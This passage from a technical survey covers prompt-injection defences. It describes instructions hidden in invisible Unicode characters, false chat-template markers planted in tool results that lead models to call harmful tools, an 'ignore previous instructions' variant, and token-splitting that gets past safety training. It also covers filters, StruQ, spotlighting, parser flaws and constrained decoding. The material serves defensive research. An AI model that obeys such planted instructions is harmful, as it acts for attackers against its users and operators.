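| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made a difference because models used it to write short programs that decoded the hidden text. Most could not reliably decode it without the tool.

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page or email. In three of the four test conditions, the system prompt told the model that invisible characters were present, and in two of those it also explained how to read them. With no hint, models followed the hidden text in at most 1.1% of runs without the tool and 11% with it. With the tool and a hint, some combinations reached 98% to 100%. Graves therefore treats the high figures as a measure of what models can decode with help. An attacker might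 supply that help through tool descriptions if an agent accepts them from strangers.

Graves also tried a hostile version of the hidden text, which told the model to ignore its previous instructions. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 followed this version less often than a neutral one, while Claude Sonnet 4 followed it more often. However, the hostile version always came with full decoding instructions and the neutral one often didn't, which may explain Sonnet's increase.

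The models also differed in which hidden text they could read. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of the instructions hidden in one of the two ways, but Claude Opus 4 followed those more often than instructions hidden in the other way. A filter tested against only one company's models could therefore miss text that another company's models would follow.

Graves shared preliminary results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication. Both companies have since released newer models, so the rates are dated. The rates do not contradict Karliner's demonstration, which needed to succeed only once for each assistant.

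### What a strict filter breaks

The obvious LangSec approach is to define the permitted characters and reject all others. This works well for a tool's name or an account number, which may need only English letters and digits. Prose is harder to restrict because people need many of the suspicious characters to write correctly.

Persian uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to stop two letters from connecting. The standard *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS 39; Davis and Suignard, 2025) gives a Persian sequence that means "a letter" with this character and "names" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without the non-joiner. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs the opposite character, the zero-width joiner.

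Joiners also hold many emoji together. The emoji for a woman who works with computers consists of a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and it splits into two pictures if a filter removes the joiner. Graves recognises this and recommends looking for suspicious patterns instead of removing every joiner. But Graves would still remove a whole block of invisible "tag" characters. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales depend on these characters, and all three would become the same black flag without them.

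Removing direction controls can reverse the meaning of a sentence as it appears on screen. One of Leroy and Davis's examples is an Arabic sentence, with the company names in Latin letters, that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google". Without its two direction controls, it can appear as "Google is a subsidiary of YouTube". The stored word order, which the model reads, stays the same, so a filter meant to make the person and the model read the text the same way could instead make them read it differently.

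### Rules that depend on context

Davis and Suignard avoid much of this damage by restricting only identifiers. Their default profile excludes both joiners. A system that wants natural Persian or Sinhala names can allow them, but only between letters where they normally change how the text looks. Regular expressions can test for these conditions, so the check stays within the simplest class of formal language. The check still lets some look-alikes through. Tamil, for example, needs a joiner in only one case, and most of the other Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without one.

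The experts disagree more about direction controls. Boucher and Anderson's simplest proposal is to ban them from source code, but they prefer a milder rule under which every control inside a comment or string must have a matching end marker, so that it cannot affect the code outside. Checking this is like checking nested brackets, which a machine with one stack can do.

Leroy and Davis argue against a ban, partly because some misleading code contains no direction controls. In one example, a loop seems to run through the Hebrew alphabet from first letter to last. It never runs because the ends of its range are reversed, which Hebrew's normal display order conceals. They want editors to display each part of the code in its grammatical order, and tools to insert the right controls for programs that show code as plain text. This treats the cause, but it protects reviewers only if their software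 follows the advice. Until then, the rule about end markers is an easier protection to add.

Detecting deceptive look-alike letters also requires context. Leroy and Davis advise against highlighting every letter that resembles an English one, because this would give Russian or Greek programmers constant false alarms. A Russian programmer may reasonably name something "HTTPЗапрос" (HTTP request). A compiler can instead warn when two different names that look alike appear in the same program. This check would miss Stenberg's altered web address if the genuine address appeared nowhere in the code.

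### A smaller Unicode

Formats such as JSON also need a general rule for which characters text may contain. *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* (Bray and Hoffman, IETF RFC 9839, August 2025) defines three sets of permitted code points that a format's designers can adopt by name. The sets are meant to exclude code points that can never represent useful text, including obsolete control codes and surrogates (2,048 code points that have a meaning only in pairs and only in one encoding). JSON permits all of these code points, and different libraries handle them unpredictably.

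Even the strictest of the three sets allows joiners, direction controls, tag characters and look-alikes, so it would stop none of the attacks in this section. Bray and Hoffman refer designers to other standards for text that people will read. Having so many standards is itself a problem. While the document was a draft, the chair of the internationalisation group at the W3C, which sets web standards, expressed concern about its purpose because several bodies were already addressing similar issues.

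A fixed list of characters also becomes outdated. Unicode had assigned characters to about 155,000 of its 1,114,112 code points by 2024, and it keeps adding more. The Unicode Consortium never removes a character, even one whose use it discourages. A filter that bans known problem characters will miss new ones, and a filter that permits only known characters will reject new letters until somebody updates it.

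### Decode, normalise, then check

A check applies only to the text it reads, so its result may no longer hold if a later stage changes that text. JSON, for example, can represent any character by an escape sequence of ordinary characters, and a filter that reads the raw JSON would find only the harmless-looking escape. Bray and Hoffman therefore apply their limits to the decoded text.

Deleting characters carries a similar risk. If an invisible character splits a forbidden word, a filter may not recognise the word, and a later program that deletes the character will restore the word. Bray and Hoffman call silent deletion of malformed text "a known security risk" and recommend rejecting the text or replacing the bad character with a visible placeholder.

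The order of case conversion and look-alike detection also matters. In July 2000 fraudsters registered an address that replaced the final l in paypal.com with a capital I. A program that converts the address to lower case before checking for look-alikes gets "paypai", which no longer looks like the real name. paultendo's *Confusable detection without NFKC* quotes developers who match look-alikes before changing case because the reverse order "would lose some information about visual confusability".

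Converting text a second time should not change the result. One online service's username conversion broke this rule. It turned small raised capitals into ordinary capitals the first time and into lower case only the second time. Someone could register another user's name in small raised capitals, request a password reset and take over that user's account.

The safest sequence is to decode the text, normalise it, check it and give the model exactly the version that passed. This is straightforward for identifiers. For prose, a filter may need NFKC normalisation to recognise forbidden words in unusual lettering, but passing on the normalised version would damage the document, for example by turning 10² into 102. If the application gives the model the original instead, the filter and the model read different strings.

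## Can text inside a prompt be mistaken for the prompt's own structure?

Even when a filter and a model receive the same string, the model reads it as tokens, and the same characters can become different tokens. This difference matters most for the markers that separate the messages in a prompt.

### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role, such as system, user, assistant or tool. The chat template joins these messages, often using reserved tokens to mark where each begins and ends, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

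Suppose a library's assistant has a standing instruction from its developer, and a visitor asks a question. A simple template would produce this sequence:

| Piece | Who supplies it | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the developer's message | Template | One reserved token |
| "Answer in one sentence." | Developer | Ordinary tokens |
| Marker that ends a message | Template | One reserved token |
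| Marker that opens the user's message | Template | One reserved token |
| "When does the library open?" | Visitor | Ordinary tokens |
| Marker that ends a message | Template | One reserved token |
| Marker that opens the model's reply | Template | One reserved token |

Without the final marker, a model may continue the visitor's question instead of answering it. Markers differ between model families and can differ between two models trained from the same base. A model that receives the wrong markers performs much worse.

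### Marker or ordinary text

Inside the model, a reserved token, or special token, is a number. It also has a spelling so that people can write it down, usually a word between brackets. Suppose the visitor pastes in a page about chat templates that quotes the end-of-message marker. The tokeniser could encode those characters as several ordinary tokens, or it could encode them as the reserved token, in which case the message would seem to end in the middle of the page. Both versions decode to the same characters, so a text log would look the same either way.

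Text inside a prompt can be mistaken for its structure because many applications turn a list of messages into one string before tokenising it. The list records who supplied each message, but in the string only markers show this, and the tokeniser can't distinguish a marker the application added from an identical one inside a message. HTML sanitisers create a similar problem when they write out a safe tree as text for the browser to parse again.

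Special tokens in a prompt's text can be mistaken for the prompt's own structure. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned about this and compared it to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command (Willison, 2024, *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*).

An application can rule out this confusion by encoding each message separately, with a tokeniser that cannot produce reserved tokens, and inserting the markers as numbers. The French company Mistral AI has done this since the second version of its tokeniser. In the first version, the markers were ordinary text that any user could type. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes the new markers as "existing only as a token ID".

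This guarantee depends on the software that builds the prompt. Mistral AI's *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates* contrasts the company's own library, which converts messages directly to numbers, with Hugging Face's, which first converts them to a string. vLLM, a program for running models on a server, passes chats for Mistral's models to Mistral's library, and its code includes a comment warning developers never to use the plain text encoder for these chats.

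Other software is less strict. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents an option, off by default, that splits special tokens into ordinary ones. The code documentation for MaxText, a model-training library, describes three settings in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested vLLM with six markers.

| Software | What happens to a marker spelled out in a message |
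|---|---|
| Mistral's library | It becomes ordinary text |
| tiktoken | It causes an error, unless the developer chooses ordinary text or the reserved token |
| Hugging Face tokenisers | It becomes the reserved token, unless the developer turns on splitting |
| vLLM 0.11.0 | It becomes the reserved token, in user messages and tool results alike |

Raising an error on the marker follows LangSec's rule about rejecting bad input, but it would also reject the visitor's harmless page. Encoding the marker as ordinary text keeps the page and is just as safe at this level.

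Hugging Face's splitting option covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the site, which share 67 distinct tokeniser configurations. In 33 of those configurations, used by 255 of the models, the option missed markers for tool calls, tool results or reasoning. These omissions matter because agents read most text from strangers through tool results.

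Zhan and colleagues also built an encoder without this gap. It processes untrusted text with a copy of the tokeniser that has the marker-detection step removed. In every model they ran, the remaining steps cannot produce a reserved token, so the design itself prevents the gap. The encoder did not change any of the 562 harmless tool results they tried. An obvious shortcut, calling the core splitting algorithm directly, handled markers correctly but lost some accents and all emoji, which tests using only markers would not have revealed.

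Some developers build prompts with web templating software, which escapes the characters that have a special meaning in HTML. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests the assumption that this escaping also protects the markers that structure a prompt. It can't protect all of them, because it changes angle brackets but not the square brackets that some model families use in theirs.

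### When a marker misleads ordinary code

A false marker can cause harm before the model processes any input. Models that accept images use placeholder markers to show where each image belongs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how vLLM failed when a message spelled out these placeholders but came with no image. The server counted the markers and looked for image data that did not exist, so a single request could stop a worker process. The flaw, which Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44222* also lists, affected versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0.

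An earlier flaw in vLLM, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025), involved the chat template's settings. The server used settings from a request before validating them, so a hostile request could delay other users' requests for long periods. Both flaws fit the shotgun-parser pattern, since the code acted on input it had not fully checked.

### What a false marker is worth to an attacker

A prompt has two boundaries. The token boundary separates reserved tokens from the tokens that data can produce, and software can enforce it exactly. The semantic boundary separates text that the model treats as instructions from text that it treats as information. This second boundary depends on what the model learned to follow in training, and no component sets it.

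Zhan and colleagues measured how much the token boundary affects whether models follow injected instructions. In each of 400 test cases, a tool result contained an instruction to call a harmful tool, with false markers that made it look like a new system message. The researchers encoded the markers as reserved tokens in one version and as ordinary text in another, keeping the characters identical. A third version replaced the markers with role labels in plain words. The table shows how often each model called the harmful tool.

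| Model | Markers as reserved tokens | Markers as ordinary text | Plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Encoding a marker as ordinary text also makes the prompt longer. To test the effect of length alone, the researchers kept the reserved tokens and added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere. Success changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, so the large drops came from losing the reserved tokens.

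Training is a likely explanation. Reserved markers appear in chat training only where a new message really begins, so a model can learn to treat them as proof that one has begun. The researchers compared three chat models, from two families, with their base models. In every pair, the chat model responded more strongly to the reserved form.

Qwen3-8B behaved differently because it could work out the false structure from the text. When the researchers turned off its reasoning, success with ordinary text fell from 75% to 36%. An earlier study by Deng and colleagues had concluded from this model that reserved tokens made no difference. That study measured the probability of the harmful call, which moved only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues reproduced the result and argue that a measure so close to its maximum could not show an effect.

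The effect was smaller in complete, multi-step tasks, at about 10 points for Qwen3-8B and 7 for a larger version. The study covers only models that people run themselves, because outsiders can't see which tokens a hosted service gives its model.

The last column of the table shows the limit of a secure tokeniser. Llama followed about half of the instructions when they contained no markers. Nothing in those words lets a tokeniser treat them differently from the rest of the document.

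### How a model tells who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally identify the source of a text. They placed identical passages of web text under different role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

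They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening in which the model, gpt-oss-20b, had written out its reasoning. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's, so the style of the text evidently had more influence than its label.

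This conversation is only one example, but Ye and colleagues found similar results in other models. They also analysed 1,000 attempts to use planted instructions to make an agent leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most. This is a correlation, so some other feature of the text might cause both the confusion and the leaks.

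Zhan and colleagues found that reserved tokens mattered greatly in three of four models, which seems to conflict with the other study, but the two studies varied different things. A genuine reserved token can be strong evidence that a new message has begun, while a model that receives no such token relies on style instead. Securing the token boundary therefore stops an attacker from using reserved tokens but not from imitating style.

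### One string, many token sequences

Ordinary text, like reserved markers, can have more than one encoding. If a vocabulary contains all the pieces, the word "cat" can be encoded as cat, c+at, ca+t or c+a+t. A word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ encodings, because each gap between letters may or may not be a split. A tokeniser emits only one of these sequences, called the canonical tokenisation. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order, so the same text always gives the same tokens.

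Models are trained almost entirely on canonical token sequences, so they might handle other sequences poorly. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 English benchmarks. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

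Unusual splits sometimes helped. Llama's score on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when the researchers grouped the digits from the right instead of the left. Models learn to cope with unusual splits during instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches them to answer requests. Before that stage, they seem to treat the splits as spelling mistakes and imitate them.

The problem is worse in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested three models in 27 languages. Random splits reduced performance by an average of 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. The drop was larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. Further training on varied splits reduced the problem, even when all the training text was in English.

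In LangSec terms, a model that copes well with non-canonical tokens is like a lenient parser. It doesn't visibly fail, but it may behave differently than it did in testing. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work by Geh and colleagues in which carefully chosen ways of splitting text into tokens got harmful English requests past a model's safety training. A text filter would not detect the unusual splits, because the text is unchanged.

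Someone who can send only text cannot choose how it is split into tokens, so a server can avoid this problem by accepting only text and tokenising it itself. If it has to accept tokens, it can decode them, encode the resulting text again and reject any sequence that changes. This test has to run on each message separately, with marker matching turned off. Under most default settings, the canonical encoding of a quoted marker is the reserved token, so a test on the whole prompt would accept that token and reject the ordinary tokens that should represent the quoted text.

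Models can also generate non-canonical token sequences. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give each such sequence some probability, usually small, and proposes restricting generation to canonical ones. Without this restriction, an agent that stores its output as text may read back different tokens from those it wrote.

### StruQ

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to secure both boundaries at once. They regard prompt injection as the latest case of an old mistake, sending commands and data through the same channel. Early payphones signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line, and callers could get free calls by producing the same tone with a toy whistle from a cereal box. Telephone engineers eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. Prepared statements solved SQL injection similarly, by taking the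 command and the user's values as separate arguments.

StruQ, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, gives a model separate inputs for the developer's instruction and the data. It works in three steps:

1. The software that builds the prompt separates the parts with reserved tokens, replacing the plain-text headings of an earlier format.
2. A filter deletes anything in the data that spells one of these tokens. It repeats until nothing changes, because deleting one string can bring together the pieces of another.
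3. The researchers train the model to ignore instructions in the data. They leave half of the training examples alone. In the others, wherever there is a data field, they add an instruction from a different example, sometimes after a fake reply and fake delimiters. The correct answer always responds only to the developer's instruction.

The filter silently repairs the data instead of rejecting it, contrary to LangSec's advice. It also deletes double hash signs, which resemble the old headings, and so damages Markdown documents that use them for subheadings. Zhan and colleagues' encoder avoids this by keeping every character.

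Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two models from 2023, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Attacks written by hand succeeded up to 96% of the time against the ordinary models and at most 2% of the time against the StruQ versions. Attacks that software had optimised for each case did better, and the strongest kind still succeeded 58% of the time against the StruQ version of Llama, down from 97% against the ordinary one. StruQ barely changed the quality of ordinary answers.

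Most of the measured protection seems to have come from the training. With both the filter and the training, plain-text headings resisted the tested false-delimiter attacks as well as reserved tokens did, although answers were slightly better with reserved tokens. In another test, the training alone stopped all six kinds of handwritten attack. This fits the distinction between the two boundaries, because most of the attacks depended on which instructions the model would obey.

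StruQ suits applications in which a developer writes the instruction and a program supplies the data. Chen and colleagues doubt that chatbot users would label the instructions in their own messages. OpenAI researchers later extended the idea to several levels of authority, with system messages above user messages and tool results at the bottom.

In later evaluations, attackers who adapted to recent defences have frequently defeated them. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, such attackers regained most of the success they had lost to secure tokenisation.

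### Spotlighting

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and needs no training. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two simple versions. Delimiting puts chosen markers before and after the text, and the system prompt explains what they mean. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character, so the marking runs throughout. In both versions, the system prompt also tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

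Delimiting is still a common baseline for agents. *RAISED* (2026), for example, tests a version that wraps every tool result in a pair of quotation-like marks.

Spotlighting addresses only the boundary of meaning. It uses ordinary characters as markers and explains them to the model in the prompt, whereas StruQ teaches the model what its delimiters mean through training. When Chen and colleagues tried a simple form of delimiting on their undefended Llama model, the success rate of a strong handwritten attack fell only from 96% to 85%. That model was small and is now old, so newer ones may follow the prompt's instructions better.

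In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers tested spotlighting by inserting a marker into emails every eight characters and warning the model about it. They found that the defence may have worked mainly because the markers broke up the tokens of the planted commands, which was not the intended reason. The model became less likely to act on those commands but could still summarise the email. If this explanation is right, the protection could weaken as models improve, since Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models generally cope better with text split into unfamiliar tokens.

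## How does a model's text become a tool call, and can a grammar guarantee the form?

The output parser has to find each tool call in the model's text and separate it from any surrounding prose or reasoning. A hosted service usually does this before it returns the reply. Anyone who runs a model on their own server has to choose a parser, because model makers have not agreed on a notation for tool calls.

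NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing (Dynamo)*, part of the documentation for a model-serving system, covers most of the tool-call notations now in use, which take about six forms.

| Form | Examples | What the parser has to find |
|---|---|---|
| JSON between tags | Hermes, Qwen2.5 | An opening tag, a JSON object with a name and arguments, and a closing tag |
| JSON after a special token | Llama 3.1, Mistral | A reserved token, then a JSON object (Llama) or a list of them (Mistral) |
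| XML | Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.7 | Nested tags for the function and each argument |
| Python | Llama 3.2, Llama 4 | A list of function calls written as Python code |
| Channels | gpt-oss | A header that addresses the message to a function, then JSON |
| Custom notation | Gemma 4 | Special markers around arguments that look like JSON but are not |

The labels inside a call also vary between models, and a Red Hat article about agents in production shows one model writing "arguments" where another writes "parameters".

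vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists more than 20 parsers, and the operator selects one by name when starting the server. Successive versions of a model can need different parsers, as GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 do. Llama 3.2 emits no token to show where its Python-style calls begin or end, so vLLM's parser for them works only if the reply contains calls and no other text.

A mismatched parser often fails without raising an error. According to Red Hat, it may miss the call, run the tool with empty arguments, keep only the first of several calls, or take arguments from the model's reasoning. The agent then plans its next step as if the last one had succeeded.

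### Parsers that guess

Some parsers try several notations in turn. The one in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.components.eval.tool_call_parser* tries the formats of gpt-oss, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, in that order, and stops at the first that matches. If none does, it accepts any JSON object that has a "name" field. A comment in the code calls the parser "intentionally permissive". NVIDIA uses it to score models after fine-tuning, so a wrong guess makes a score inaccurate but doesn't run a tool.

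selectools, a Python library for building agents, applies similar methods to calls that will run. selectools' *Parser Module* explains that if the JSON is malformed, the parser replaces every single quotation mark with a double one, or escapes every line break, and tries again. It accepts three names for the field that identifies the tool. If the arguments are missing, it supplies an empty set. It returns the first call it can construct, ignores the rest, and leaves validation of the tool until later.

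Ambi, an agent framework written in Rust, also tries to recover calls left incomplete because the model reached its output length limit. According to Ambi's *Tool Parser*, the framework cuts the text at the last closing brace and parses what remains.

These are modern shotgun parsers because they guess what the model's output was meant to be and pass the result to code that has not yet checked it.

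Their developers do this because models make small mistakes in JSON. The selectools documentation lists "Lenient by Design" and "No False Negatives" as principles, and says it is "better to parse a slightly malformed tool call than to reject a valid one". Red Hat argues that an agent that plans five steps but can reliably execute only three is no more useful than an agent with no tools. It wants servers to treat "arguments" and "parameters" as the same field and to keep working when an update changes a model's format.

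The selectools argument depends on a false positive doing little harm, which may be true of a web search but not of a payment. According to the library's documentation, an ordinary record with a person's name and age can look like a tool call, so selectools turns the parser off when a developer has asked for structured output. Leniency also causes some of the silent failures on Red Hat's list. If a lenient parser can't find the expected field and supplies empty arguments, the tool runs with the wrong input, whereas a strict parser would report an error.

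Accepting two known field names is less risky, because a developer can write both into the grammar. The grammar is then lenient but definite, like the BGP rule for malformed updates. When Ambi can't recover a call at all, it reports the format error to the model and requests a correction. This fallback is stricter than cutting text, and it takes another turn but requires no guessing.

### Flaws in the parsers of inference servers

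Von Hippel and Miyazono warned about bugs in output parsers. Published advisories describe several bugs of this kind in inference servers, the programs that run models and answer requests.

The most serious flaws let the model's text run as code. Python's eval function executes any expression it receives, and programmers sometimes use it as a quick way to turn text into a value. vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder called eval on any argument whose type it did not recognise. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), a user with access to the server could run any code on it by getting the model to pass that code as an argument. The flaw affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, but only on servers whose operators had turned on automatic tool calling with this parser. Version 0.10.1.1 fixed it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (2025) dates the advisory to August 2025.

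The same mistake appeared in another server the next year. Averlon's *CVE-2026-61539* reports that Xinference passed the text of Llama 3 tool calls to eval in version 2.5.0 and earlier. An attacker needed no account, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Version 2.7.0 fixed it.

Both flaws break LangSec's rule against giving input-handling code more computational power than its job needs. A small parser is enough to read a number or a list, but eval interprets a whole programming language.

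A different flaw in vLLM came from a regular expression in its parser for Python-style calls. The expression had several layers of nested repetition, so the matching engine could divide the same text in a huge number of ways, and it tried them all when a match failed. In the measurements in GCVE's *GHSA-W6Q7-J642-7C25* (2025), a hostile string of 70 characters took half a second, one of 86 took 13 seconds, and one of 102 took more than five minutes. Meanwhile, the server might not release the graphics memory the request was using. NVD's *CVE-2025-48887 Detail* lists the affected versions as 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.9.0.

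The fix reduced the running time from exponential to quadratic, but according to the advisory the expression may still cause trouble. The problem was avoidable, because the pattern describes a regular language, the simplest class of formal language, and a machine with fixed memory could check it in time proportional to the length of the text. The engine was slow because it used backtracking. A regular expression was also probably the wrong tool, since arguments in Python can nest to any depth.

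### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding tackles the problem from the other end, by preventing the model from writing a malformed call. A model generates text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picking one. A grammar engine intervenes between those two actions:

1. It keeps track of its current position in the grammar, given the text so far.
2. It finds every token that could come next in some valid output.
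3. It masks the other tokens, which sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. The server picks a token from what remains, and the engine advances its position.

Suppose a payment tool has a field for whether the payment is urgent, and the grammar permits only the tokens "true" and "false" in that field.

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking and renormalising |
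|---|---|---|
| true | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| false | 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| All others, such as "yes" | 0.6 | 0 |

The model is still three times as likely to write "true" as "false". Without the constraint, it would have written something else most of the time.

The slow step is finding the permitted tokens, because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens and the permitted set changes after each one is generated. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives a fast method for regular expressions. A regular expression corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of states, and the permitted tokens depend only on the current state. An engine can therefore compute the list for every state in advance and look it up during generation.

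Willard and Louf's example is a grammar for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the engine masks only "A". If the model picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. If it picks "1", every token except "A" is still available. They released the method in a library called Outlines. Earlier researchers had also masked tokens, but they commonly tested the entire vocabulary at every step.

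JSON is harder because its objects nest, so the engine needs a stack. A single token may contain two closing braces, and whether it is valid depends on which objects are open and whether the outer one still lacks a required field. An engine can't prepare a list of valid tokens for every possible stack. XGrammar, now a widely used engine, sorts the tokens at each position in the grammar into those that are always valid there, those that never are, and a small remainder whose validity depends on the stack. It checks only the remainder during generation.

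Agents are harder to constrain because they mix free text with tool calls, and each request may offer a different set of tools. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write freely until it produces a tag that opens a call, then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call ends. It also reuses the parts of grammars that requests share. In the paper's tests, preparing the grammar took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the earlier XGrammar. In complete runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters, constrained generation was at most 6% slower than unconstrained generation, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave tool calls unconstrained.

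In LangSec terms, constrained decoding uses a recogniser to control what the model writes. The program that reads the call still needs a parser, which has to agree with the recogniser but doesn't always. XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* explains that the engine treats markers as strings by default, so a model may spell out a marker from several ordinary tokens. A parser that looks for the reserved token will then fail to parse a call that the grammar accepted. XGrammar has an option that requires the reserved tokens, but it covers only five of the model formats.

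### What strict modes do

Model providers offer constrained decoding through a setting usually called "strict". The developer describes each tool's arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted fields, types and values. The provider converts this schema to a grammar and masks tokens that the grammar doesn't allow. OpenAI's strict mode works this way even when the model is free to decide whether to call a tool.

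According to an earlier edition of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server accepted the strict setting so as not to break programs that sent it, but ignored it. A developer who switched from OpenAI to vLLM could have lost the guarantee without seeing an error. vLLM now enforces the setting. It also constrains arguments whenever the developer requires a call or names the function. If tool calls are optional and no tool is strict, vLLM generates text without constraints, and the parser then extracts any calls. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that how strictly providers enforce a schema still varies by vendor and version.

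A strict mode usually requires a simpler schema. NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)* describes how the Dynamo serving system checks strict tools. Every object must list all its fields as required and forbid any others, so an optional field must accept null instead of being left out. Dynamo also rejects keywords for conditions and for most combinations of schemas, and it limits nesting to ten levels below the outermost object. It returns an error if a strict schema breaks any of these rules. The restrictions follow LangSec's advice to keep the input language as simple as the task allows.

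If Dynamo can't build a safe grammar for part of a schema, it relaxes the constraints on that part, and in some cases it leaves the whole call unconstrained instead of rejecting the request. This keeps old applications running, but their developers may wrongly believe that every call is guaranteed to match the schema.

### How much of a schema do engines enforce?

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six engines on most of them. They distinguished between accepting a schema and producing output that satisfies it. The table shows both for two of their collections, one of simple function calls and one of GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

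| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grammar | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | under 1% |

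OpenAI and Google accepted few of the large schemas, but OpenAI's output satisfied every one that it accepted. LangSec recommends rejecting unenforceable schemas at the start, since the developer then learns at once that the provider can't enforce them. The open engines accepted more schemas but failed more often on those they accepted. Their figures are not directly comparable with the providers', because some of their failures were timeouts, especially for Outlines, and they ran with a model of only 1 billion parameters.

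Geng and colleagues also ran the four open engines on the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 test categories. An engine can be too strict and block valid output, or too permissive and allow invalid output. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only three categories but was too permissive in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 but was too permissive in only one. An engine that ignores a rule it doesn't support looks more capable than one that reports an error, but it gives no warning that the rule isn't being enforced.

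These results are nearly two years old, and engines have improved, but gaps remain. When *STAGE* (2026) tested XGrammar through vLLM, XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 schemas. The other 53 used keywords it didn't support, such as the one that requires every item in a list to be different.

The fields of a JSON object may appear in any order, so a machine that checks for required fields has to track which ones it has already seen. With k required fields, there are 2ᵏ possible sets. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that any fixed-memory machine for this task needs at least 2ᵏ states, which is more than a million for 20 fields. A context-free grammar also has to grow exponentially with the number of required fields.

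Engines commonly avoid this by requiring fields to appear in one order. XGrammar uses the schema's order by default. It can allow any order, but NVIDIA warns that this weakens the checks for missing and repeated fields. A fixed order fits the LangSec principle that each value should have only one written form, but it excludes valid output that the model may be more likely to produce. Cao and colleagues' engine instead separately records which fields have been written, using one bit for each. They designed it for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once. One such model's accuracy on a function-calling benchmark rose from 37% with a fixed order to 82% with any order. It is unclear whether ordinary models, which write from left to right, would gain as much.

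### Does the grammar make answers worse?

Masking can change which valid answer the model gives. Suppose a model starts its reply with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. Without masking, about 8% of its valid replies would start with A (0.009 out of 0.109). Constrained decoding checks only whether a valid continuation exists, so 90% of replies still start with A and are then forced into wording that had a very low probability under the model.

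Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write 89,000, but the grammar forbids the comma. Unable to write the number as it usually would, the model might write 890000, which is a valid number but ten times too large.

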